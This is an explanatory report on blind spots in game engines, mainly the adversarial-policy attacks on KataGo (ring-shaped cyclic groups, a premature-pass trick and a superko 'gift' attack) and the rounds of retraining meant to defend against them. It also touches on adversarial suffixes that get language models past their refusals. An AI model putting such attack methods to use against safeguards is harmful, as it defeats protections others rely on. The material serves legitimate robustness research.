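# Narrow self-play data versus broad pretraining as an explanation for blind spots in game engines

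## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Game engines are programs that play board games such as chess and Go. The strongest have outplayed every human for years. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Yet some engines misjudge positions that an amateur reads correctly. In the best-known example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. It won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe.

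One explanation for blind spots in game engines is that their training data is too narrow. Engines like KataGo learn from games against themselves, which cover only a small fraction of the positions the rules allow. If that is why they fail, it seems that language models should have fewer such failures, since they learn from a large and varied body of human writing. That inference could be wrong even if the explanation is right, so the two need separate tests.

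### How an engine learns

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the basic design of game programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. People wrote the evaluation function by hand in older chess programs. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns its evaluation function from scratch, and KataGo uses a refined version of the same method.

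The engine is built around a neural network with two outputs. For any position, the policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates who will win. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy output to a player's intuition and the engine's search to the lines a player works out in their head.

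The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs many short simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible moves, choosing the move with the highest sum Q + U at every step. Q is the average score from earlier simulations that played that move. U is a bonus for moves that the policy output rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network scores it, and that score updates the averages along the path. The engine then picks its move according to how many visits each candidate received.

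Self-play supplies the training data. The engine plays both sides of a game to the end, and for each position it stores the visit shares from the search (π) and the final result (z). Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, which Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write as

(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

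The first term pulls the value output v towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy output p towards the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. Because the opponent is always an equally strong copy of the engine, the difficulty rises with the engine's skill.

In the standard self-play recipe, a position enters the training data only if the engine reaches it in its own games. The search then scores positions with the network trained on this data, so if the network's value output is wrong across a whole family of positions, searching deeper may only repeat the error.

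### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in a very large body of mostly human text, and training reduces the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the token that came next). Post-training then uses much less data. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes them more or less likely based on a score. Models learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training.

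The contrast between an engine trained only on its own games and a language model trained only on human text is less accurate than it was a few years ago, because reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition to language model training and some of it is now self-play. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe reinforcement learning as central to improving language models on hard reasoning tasks, and note that researchers mostly study it in isolation from the pretraining before it. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveys methods in which models generate their own training tasks and learn from them. One neglected problem it lists is how the starting data relate to the domains in which people later test the model.

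### What counts as a blind spot

In this report, a blind spot is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system fails badly and systematically.

"Otherwise strong" excludes general weakness. A beginner at chess loses in every kind of position, and nobody would call that a blind spot. Wang and colleagues check for the difference by looking for a circle of results. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary were simply a better Go player than KataGo, it would have beaten the amateurs too.

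"Badly and systematically" excludes ordinary imperfection. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) distinguish superhuman play from perfect play, meaning an optimal move in every legal position. They trained an AlphaZero-style engine on Connect Four, a game that computers have solved completely, and compared its moves with the solver's. The engine chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in each of 60 complete games. Errors scattered over the whole game like this are not a blind spot. KataGo's errors differ because they cluster around one recognisable shape and because a player far below KataGo's level can see them.

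*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives an older, narrower definition, in which blind spots are regions where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment does not match the real one. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. The cause of blind spots is in dispute here, so this report needs the broader definition, which does not specify a cause.

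### The diagnosis

The first half of the claim, the diagnosis, is that engines have blind spots because self-play visits too narrow a range of positions.

There was good reason to expect self-play to prevent blind spots. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Even in practice, an engine should come across any easily found trick during self-play and learn to counter it. On this view, an engine that has played millions of games against itself has already faced its toughest opponent.

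The best reply is that the opponent shares the engine's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a certain kind of group as safe. The copy it plays against makes the same error, so it doesn't attack, and no game ends with the capture that would have corrected the mistake. The mistake also degrades later training data because, as Kong and colleagues note, errors in the policy and value outputs affect the search targets that the next round of self-play produces.

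*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) documents a loop of this sort. To save computing power, an earlier version of the training system left the tail of very long games out of its main training targets and searched those positions less deeply. The resulting model often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the move limit. That produced more unfinished games, whose unreliable results made the network worse at finishing. Putting properly searched endgame positions back into training closed the gap in coverage. This gap was visible because ordinary games often reach endings, but a gap in positions that neither copy aims for would not show up in the engine's results.

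Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack, told Ars Technica that KataGo gets "weaker the further away it gets from the games it saw during training" (quoted in Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs*). He was talking about an earlier exploit, in which the adversary tricks KataGo into passing too soon while behind on points, which ends the game, and not about the exploit that uses rings of stones. In the same sentence he also said, though people tend to leave it out, that KataGo "generalizes well to many novel strategies". So unfamiliarity alone does not make KataGo collapse, and something else has to explain why some unfamiliar positions are harmless and others fatal.

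Grupen and colleagues checked an AlphaZero-style network on every legal position in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to make this possible. The engine played perfectly, but the network's value output was wrong in many positions, sometimes confidently predicting a loss in a won game. The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. With search, the engine still chose good moves, which hid the errors. One would expect this pattern if the diagnosis is correct, although the errors did no harm in this game.

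### The prediction

The second half of the claim is the prediction that models pretrained on broad human data have fewer blind spots. It rarely appears explicitly in print, so it is fairest not to attribute it to anyone in particular.

Grupen and colleagues come close to this claim in the ethical statement at the end of their paper, where they write that self-play algorithms are especially prone to problems of safety and reliability "because they do not observe any human-provided data during training". This is a conjecture, since none of their experiments trains an engine on human games. It also doesn't address what language models gain from broad pretraining.

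*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) comes closest to making this prediction. In its experiments, language models improved through self-play in cooperative and partly competitive games, where earlier work had led people to expect little benefit. One suggested reason is that a language model's training text comes from a population of people, so self-play with such a model "might actually function more similarly to population play", meaning training against many different opponents. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to explain its results and does not test it on blind spots.

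A good case for the prediction would also point out that human text has many authors, so no one person's habits decide what it includes. It holds the work of beginners and experts, and of people arguing, making mistakes and correcting each other. It also contains explicit general rules. For example, a Go primer explains that a chain of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it, whatever the chain's shape. A reader who understands this does not need to see many ring-shaped chains to know that the rule applies to them. An engine that learns only from positions and results has to work the rule out from cases, and may settle on a shortcut that works for the common ones.

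There is reason to doubt the explanation even before any test, because self-play data need not be narrow. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) notes that in games a simulator can put the agent in any state, while language models learn to respond to prompts that mostly come from people. An engine's developers could start its games from any position, though they usually choose the opening position. Self-play can even produce broad data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator creates training material for a model without any human examples. Pretraining on this material transferred to images, music and speech better than pretraining on text from hand-designed grammars, but the grammars did better on text and code, which their output resembles.

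### Frequency times error

Underneath the diagnosis is some simple arithmetic. Write f(s) for the share of the training data made up of position s, and e(s) for the network's error there. Leaving aside the small penalty on large weights, training reduces the sum

L = Σ f(s) · e(s)

Suppose, for illustration, that self-play reaches a region R of similar positions in a fraction f = 0.05% of games. Even if the engine misplays R every time, the mistakes can change the result of at most one self-play game in 2,000, which nobody watching its overall strength would notice. But if an opponent who knows about R can steer 95% of games there, f rises to 95%, and the same mistakes by the same network can decide 1,900 times as many games.

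The sum also shows why training may not correct such an error. A network has limited capacity, so learning to handle R correctly may make it slightly worse elsewhere. If R is 0.05% of the data, and a change to the network removes an error of size 1 in R but adds an error of size δ everywhere else, the sum falls only if 0.0005 × 1 is greater than 0.9995 × δ. Training therefore favors the change only if δ is below about 0.0005.

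This argument is incomplete, though. With enough capacity and training, the error would go to zero wherever f is above zero, however small. Networks also often do well on inputs that weren't in their training data. Low frequency explains why an error can persist, but not why the network made it in the first place. Explaining that requires knowing what the network learned from common positions and why that doesn't hold in R.

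The same sum applies to a language model, with passages of text in place of positions and −log(probability) as the error. A broad corpus does not necessarily give R a larger share. Suppose Go games make up 0.01% of a corpus and R turns up in 0.05% of that material, as before. R's share of the corpus is then 0.0001 × 0.0005, or five parts in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower than in the self-play data. Adding recipes, court judgments and computer code would broaden the corpus but lower that share further.

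Breadth is how many kinds of material a training set contains, and coverage is how often it contains the particular kind of input used to test the system. The diagnosis that narrow self-play data causes blind spots is about coverage, while the prediction that broad pretraining would reduce them assumes that a broad training set also has the needed coverage.

A defender of the prediction has two answers. The first is that raw counts matter as well as shares. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, five parts in 100 million is still 500,000 tokens. The second is transfer: what a model learns from other material may lower e(s) even where f(s) is tiny, as with the rule in the Go primer. Transfer is the more interesting answer because it would make breadth valuable in its own right. To test it, one would train two copies of a network, adding examples of R for one and an equal amount of varied material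 without R for the other. If only the copy trained on R improves, the improvement came from coverage.

### Rival explanations

Narrow data is one suspect among several. Each of the others suggests its own experiment.

| Explanation | Keep the same | Change | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training data | Network and objective | The positions in training | The failure shrinks with new data |
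| Network design | Training data | The architecture | The failure shrinks with a new design |
| Input representation | Data, design and objective | What the network receives about each position | The failure shrinks with richer input |
| Training objective | Data and design | The loss or its targets | The failure shrinks with a new loss |
| The attacker's search | The system under attack | The effort spent looking for failures | More effort turns up more failures |

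Network design matters because every architecture makes some solutions easy to learn and others hard, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. Many Go engines use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points on the board. Information about a long closed chain has to pass through many layers, and a network may never learn to compute the chain's properties correctly. Separating the effect of architecture from that of training data requires training a new architecture on the same data as the old one. That data must be a fixed set of recorded games, because a new network trained by self-play would play different games and so generate different data.

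Ramakrishnan and colleagues study input representation as an explanation for blind spots. If two situations give an agent the same input but require different actions, it cannot act correctly in both, however much it trains in the simulator. In its strict form, this explanation is unlikely in Go, where the network's input includes every stone. It is more plausible for language models, which receive tokens instead of letters.

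The training objective is hard to separate from the data. The sum above combines the frequencies with the decision to average over them, and a blind spot may need both. An objective that gave more weight to the worst cases might remove the failure without adding new positions. Grupen and colleagues blame the objective for another fault, the tendency of the policy and value outputs to contradict each other, since nothing in the loss requires them to agree.

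Kong and colleagues separated these causes by changing one thing at a time while keeping the self-play procedure and the amount of search constant. They used Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses.

| Version of the engine | Optimal moves, 9×10 board | Optimal moves, 10×11 board |
|---|---|---|
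| Standard AlphaZero | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Several recent positions as input | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| Extra training term for solver-approved moves | 94.8% | 100% |

Richer input did not help, but a stronger training signal helped a lot. This is evidence that representation was not the bottleneck in this game. It is weaker evidence about the objective, because the extra term also supplied the solver's correct answers, which self-play would have had to discover. The improved engine's score fell from 100% to 82.9% on positions sampled from random play on the larger board.

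The attacker's search is a different kind of rival explanation, because it concerns which failures people know about. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until a trained adversary uncovered them. That adversary could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo and got a clear signal of success in every game. Another system may look sound only because nobody has attacked it that hard.

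This matters most for the prediction, which compares two kinds of system. To isolate it, a comparison must give an engine and a language model the same test, spend the same effort on finding failures in each, and allow for differences in general strength. Suppose an engine errs in 1% of ordinary positions and 90% of those in R, while a language model errs in 30% and 60%. The model does better in R, and its error rate there is only twice its usual rate, against 90 times for the engine. By the definition above, the engine has the blind spot and the model is mostly just weak. It would be odd to count that as a success for broad pretraining, so a fair test needs a task at which both are good.

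It also matters which stage of a language model's training a test examines. Adversarial suffixes are strings, found by automated search, that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Refusal comes largely from post-training, so its failure may reflect thin coverage in the smaller post-training dataset, even if pretraining was broad.

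## Cyclic groups in Go: a failure on positions self-play almost never reaches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Eyespace Values in Go* (Landman, 1996) sets out the rules of capture. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a single unit, often called a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A chain that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent can never fill either eye, because the rules forbid placing a stone that would have no liberties.

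Most chains are lines with a few branches. A cyclic group is a chain that joins up with itself to form a large ring, usually with some enemy stones inside. Rings follow the same capture rule as other chains.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim. The training resembles KataGo's own, except that the adversary plays the victim instead of a copy of itself and learns only from its own moves. It therefore gets better at beating the victim, but not necessarily at Go. Its search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The researchers could query this network but did not use its weights.

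The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo first and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits (positions examined) per move.

The paper's first version, in 2022, reported only the trick that gets KataGo to pass too soon. The researchers then blocked that trick with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They trained a new adversary against the patched engine, and it found the attack that uses cyclic groups. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, just under 14% of the researchers' minimum estimate of 15,881 days for KataGo.

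| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | Network alone, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

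The adversary itself plays badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. These games are an imperfect test of its strength, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played people, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed the results much.

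Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and an expert-level amateur, annotated a typical game in *Game analysis*. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also have been well ahead against such weak play. At move 20, the adversary began a small square of four stones that would normally look dead. From move 74, it slowly surrounded the ring of KataGo stones that formed around the square. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

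Wang and colleagues found that more search helped KataGo. In ten deciding positions that it had misplayed at 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough for it to choose a winning move in eight. But the adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps more moves in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits.

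In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a Go forum discussion, KataGo's creator David Wu explains how so much search can fail. The search favours moves that the policy output ranks highly, so it takes a long time to first visit a good move that is ranked very low. If the network also misevaluates the resulting position, the visit doesn't reveal that the move was good. When this happens several moves in a row, even 10 million visits may not be enough.

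### The same mistake in other engines

A failure found only in KataGo could come from its particular code or training run, so Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines that learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines, and the adversary loses to novices.

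The low rates probably don't mean that these engines judge rings better. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, on test positions and found that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo did. He suggests that differences in style can make an engine harder or easier to lure into building a ring, but that the bigger factor is that the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

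Pelrine's own games support this. After studying the adversary's play, he used the same strategy without computer help. *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on the KGS server. In the remaining game he captured the ring but was too far behind to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. Against Leela Zero, he won a game at 100,000 visits and six of nine at 4,096.

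A person can learn the strategy and use it against several engines, so it must work on a whole class of positions rather than rely on a memorised sequence of moves. The weakness it exploits is therefore a blind spot in the full sense. The transfer also shows that the engines share the cause of this weakness, but it doesn't identify that cause. There are at least two candidates, since the engines all learned from self-play and all use convolutional networks.

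### Counting round a ring

The best-developed explanation, Wu's, involves both. It starts from the fact that each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points, so information about a stone ten points away needs about ten layers to arrive.

Training doesn't specify how the network should judge whether a chain is safe. It could learn a simple method, such as keeping running totals of liberties. At each stone, the network would add the liberties beside that stone to the total arriving from one side, then pass the new total to the other side.

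A row of four stones, A to D, with 2, 1, 0 and 2 liberties beside them has 5 liberties if no liberty touches two stones. B receives a total of 2 from A and a total of 2 from C (0 beside C and 2 beside D). Adding the 1 beside B gives the correct count of 5, and the other three stones also reach 5. Extra layers don't change the count, because nothing further arrives once the totals have reached the ends of the row. Chains with branches are also counted correctly, because each branch has an end.

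In a ring of 16 stones that outlines a five-by-five square, suppose only four liberties are left, each beside a different stone. A total that travels clockwise never reaches an end, so it counts the same liberties again on each lap. It is 4 after 16 layers, or one lap, and 8 after 32. The anticlockwise total grows in the same way, and the network adds the two. The table gives the result at a stone with no liberty beside it, both for the ring and for the same chain after one such stone has changed colour, which breaks the ring.

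| Layers | Broken ring (4 liberties) | Closed ring (4 liberties) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | 24 |

The opponent needs four moves to capture either chain, but the closed ring appears to have 24 liberties. A real network learns each layer separately, so it would not add liberties this neatly. Still, an overcount is consistent with KataGo's overconfidence. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

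To count correctly, the network would have to track which empty points it had already counted. Wu compares failing to do so to a common programming mistake, forgetting to mark visited points in code that explores a set of connected points. Such code still works on a branching tree, but on a loop it keeps revisiting the same points. Leaving out the marking makes the code shorter and saves memory. For similar reasons, a neural network may learn the simpler method as long as both methods give the same answers on its training data.

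The simple method works on nearly all of that data. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape. In *Ars Technica article about go*, another forum thread, Wu adds that many of the large rings that do occur are safe anyway. In those games the network overcounts the liberties but still gets the right result, so training has no wrong result to correct.

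### How strong the evidence is

The most direct evidence comes from edited positions. When Wu changed positions that KataGo misjudged so that the ring no longer closed, while keeping the enclosed stones surrounded and preserving other tactical features, the error went away. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay inside the ring or outside it. A commenter doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group, but it solves them only when there is no large ring.

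In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" and gave more of his evidence. KataGo has an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could follow the prediction for a single chain as he added and removed connections. Across many positions, the big mistake appeared when he added the link that closed the ring.

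Years earlier, he had also trained smaller networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a long chain had an eye at one end, these networks rated the nearby stones as safe but not the distant ones. This is good evidence that such networks pass information along a chain step by step, but it doesn't show that they count liberties repeatedly around a ring.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations, the values its network computes inside its layers, on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to open or close a ring but not to change the best move or who was winning. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid with one value per board point) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed between this network and a later one whose training had included ring positions.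 As a check, they also moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

So the network does respond to whether a ring is closed, and the response appears deep in the network, as expected if information has to travel a long way first. But the researchers caution that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. The theory predicts a running total inside KataGo that keeps growing as it goes round a ring, and nobody has found one yet.

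Parts of KataGo's design also fit the theory poorly. Wu's 2019 paper on the engine, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes global pooling, which takes averages and maximums over the whole board and makes them available at every point, so information doesn't have to travel only from neighbour to neighbour. But a whole-board average doesn't give the number of liberties of a particular chain, so global pooling may be little help with rings.

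A more serious difficulty is that KataGo receives liberty counts as input. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary code computes them because engines sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty. It isn't obvious why a network given accurate counts would compute its own inaccurate ones. Perhaps it is adding up something broader than liberties. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, Wu refers to "eyes and/or liberties", and a group's safety also depends on eyes it has yet to make and on how its loosely connected parts will join up.

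Wu is more than 70% confident that the theory is broadly right, meaning that the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings together are the main reason for the failure. The experiments support about that much confidence. There is very strong evidence that a closed ring triggers the error. Repeated counting is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Whether rarity is the cause

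The diagnosis is right only if the failure comes partly from the scarcity of rings in self-play, and not just from the network's design. Ladders give a reason to doubt that. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board, often the first tactic a beginner learns, and its outcome can depend on a stone on the far side, many moves away. Wang and colleagues report that many engines misjudge ladders, sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids this because its developers added hand-written code that reads ladders for it. It seems an engine can fail at a basic tactic if the tactic is a bad enough fit for its network.

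KataGo's trouble with large groups also extends beyond rings. Partway through training, the adversary was beating KataGo, which was playing without search, by attacking large chains with few liberties, most of which were not rings. KataGo with 4,096 visits defeated that version of the attack almost every time, whereas attacks using rings still worked against deep search.

The adversary's network is evidence on the other side. It is also convolutional and far smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers against 40, yet it captures rings reliably enough to win nearly all its games. The obvious difference is that its training games were full of rings. It may have learned to handle only the kinds it builds itself, and Pelrine's analysis of its losses suggests that it may misjudge some rings too. Still, a convolutional network can evidently learn a good deal about rings if it sees enough of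 them. Nor is a convolutional design necessary for the failure, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that cyclic attacks also beat an engine built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

This evidence fits the diagnosis fairly well. KataGo's worst errors are concentrated in positions that its self-play games almost never contained, and a smaller network that constantly encountered such positions learned to exploit them. Rarity does not explain why KataGo overestimates the safety of rings in particular. Explaining that requires something like Wu's account of what KataGo learned from ordinary chains.

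### Rings in human games

Human games would not have filled the gap. Landman describes groups that survive only because of a ring as "extremely rare, but not unknown" in actual play. *False eyes and snakes*, a web page about such shapes, gives five professional examples from 1967 to 2019. That list is surely incomplete, and it covers rings that save a group, whereas KataGo fails on rings that look safe but are not. But Wu also says that a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the news among Go commentators.

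KataGo had probably seen far more rings than any person. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 56.6 million games. If 0.1% of those games, the upper end of Wu's estimate, contained a ring in doubt, that would be 56,600 games. At the same rate, an amateur who had played 5,000 games would have seen five. The true rate may be much lower, but the ratio would stay the same. So more practice doesn't explain why amateurs read these positions correctly.

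People also use shortcuts that fail on rings. Go players usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the points diagonally next to it. A false eye can't be relied on to keep a group alive. Landman points out that this test can give the wrong answer if the group loops around the eye. A group can then live with two eyes that both look false. The general definition of life covers this case without a special exception, though Go players have treated it as a paradox. Under that definition, a group lives if it completely surrounds at least two eyes and each of its chains touches at least two of them. A player who knows the definition can use it when the shortcut fails.

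A player who is unsure about a ring can go around it and count each empty point once. A network trained only on records of human games would have to learn that rule from examples, as KataGo did, and probably from fewer of them.

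## Retraining KataGo with new positions, new opponents and a new network

Rings are rare in self-play, and the engines that misjudge them mostly use convolutional networks, so the original attack could not show whether the training data or the network design caused the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by five researchers, four of whom had worked on that attack, reports three attempts to remove it. One trained KataGo on ring positions, one trained it against a hostile opponent, and one replaced the network's design. The researchers wanted a defence, but because each attempt changed a different suspected cause, together the attempts also test what causes the weakness.

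After each change, the researchers trained new adversaries against the new network, because a network can learn to beat one opponent without learning to evaluate rings of stones.

### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers made the first change in December 2022, when they set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the original attack. KataGo then played both sides to the end. When a game starts with a ring already in danger, one side is much more likely to capture it than in ordinary self-play, and the result corrects the value output. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these too, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

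Wu estimates that rings whose status is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a share of 0.3% would at least triple their frequency.

The old attack soon failed in most games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of the researchers' results, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The network from before the change had lost every such game.

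The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary, meaning that they continued its training, this time against the newer networks.

| KataGo network | Adversary trained to beat | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring positions | June 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
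| December 2023 | December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | December 2023 network | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | May 2024 network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |

The fall in the adversary's win rate from 65% to 3% is the best evidence here for the diagnosis. It came after KataGo's developer added positions from the adversary to the training data in February 2024. Until then, the adversary had beaten every network of the same design that the researchers tried, including the December 2023 network, and ordinary training had done nothing to stop it. The adversary and the network's design stayed the same, so the new positions are by far the most likely cause.

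The earlier improvement is harder to interpret because the developers also changed the network's design during 2023, and nobody trained a parallel version of KataGo without the ring positions.

But the improvement did not extend to rings in general. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 more days of training on one V100 GPU. Even counting the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, its training used about 9% as much computing power as KataGo's. Its rings are larger and more oblong than those of the original attack. A human expert could also carry out this attack by hand.

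The defence did help. None of the later adversaries did as well against retrained networks at 65,536 visits as the original had against the June 2022 network at 10 million. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside its rings every time, perhaps because KataGo had learned to handle most of the alternatives. KataGo also learned to resist this adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original, so some of what it learned from one set of rings may have helped with another.

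KataGo's developers start about 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. These positions improve its play in tricky openings, such as the Flying Dagger, and its analysis of human games. The developers have done this since at least 2021, though the share may have been different then. The network that lost 97% of its games to the original adversary had therefore trained on more varied positions than pure self-play supplies. That variety helped with the openings it covered but gave no obvious protection against rings. This evidence is only suggestive without a copy of KataGo trained on the opening position alone for comparison, but it fits the idea that coverage of the relevant positions matters more than breadth.

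### A weakness in a common shape

The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage new strategies, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the newer network. It learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. They estimate that 64 visits are enough to make this network stronger than any human. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

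The attack depends on superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a stone in a small space and needlessly plays a second one, which lets the adversary capture both by placing one stone. Superko forbids KataGo from capturing that stone in return, because this would restore the board to its position before KataGo played the second stone. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that one of its dead groups now comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

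A human player would not offer the two stones. Offering them wouldn't help KataGo even without superko. KataGo had also trained under superko rules, and its input marks the points where superko forbids a move.

Wu examined the network's outputs in these positions. KataGo's input includes the rules, so he could change the version of superko without moving any stones. The predictions did not change, even though the superko rule determined the winner.

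Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the moves have come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. He estimates that the version of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of all positions. A network can therefore predict results very well while ignoring that input, and this one apparently learned to do so.

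This problem differs from the one the diagnosis describes. KataGo had trained on plenty of examples of the shape, but nearly all of them supported the wrong conclusion, and more self-play of the usual kind would mostly add similar examples. It lacked examples of the exception, where the familiar shape and the rarely relevant rule combine to change the result.

Wu's account of rings also describes a method that works on common cases and fails on a rare one. But a ring is itself an unusual shape, whereas in the gift attack only the circumstances are unusual. Counting how often each shape appears in the training data would therefore have identified large rings as a risk but missed the gift attack.

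After Wu, KataGo's developer, added positions from the gift attack to its training in February 2024, the adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games. Wu describes the weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, shallower than the one involving rings, so search corrects it more easily. Older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions when he checked them, so the training on rings probably did not cause the weakness.

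### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If self-play hides errors because both copies make them, an opponent that doesn't share them should expose them. The second experiment tested this over nine rounds of attack and defence, starting with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's new games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength.

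KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits, and with a little search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. It rarely won every game, although the adversaries were poor Go players. A ninth adversary, then trained against the final network, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed in the ring's size and position, and especially in the group of stones inside it. One built a very large group there, and the last one favoured a small diamond. To people, these are minor variations. The defence is always to capture the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties, before the opponent captures the ring. The researchers expect that anyone who can beat one of these attacks could beat them all.

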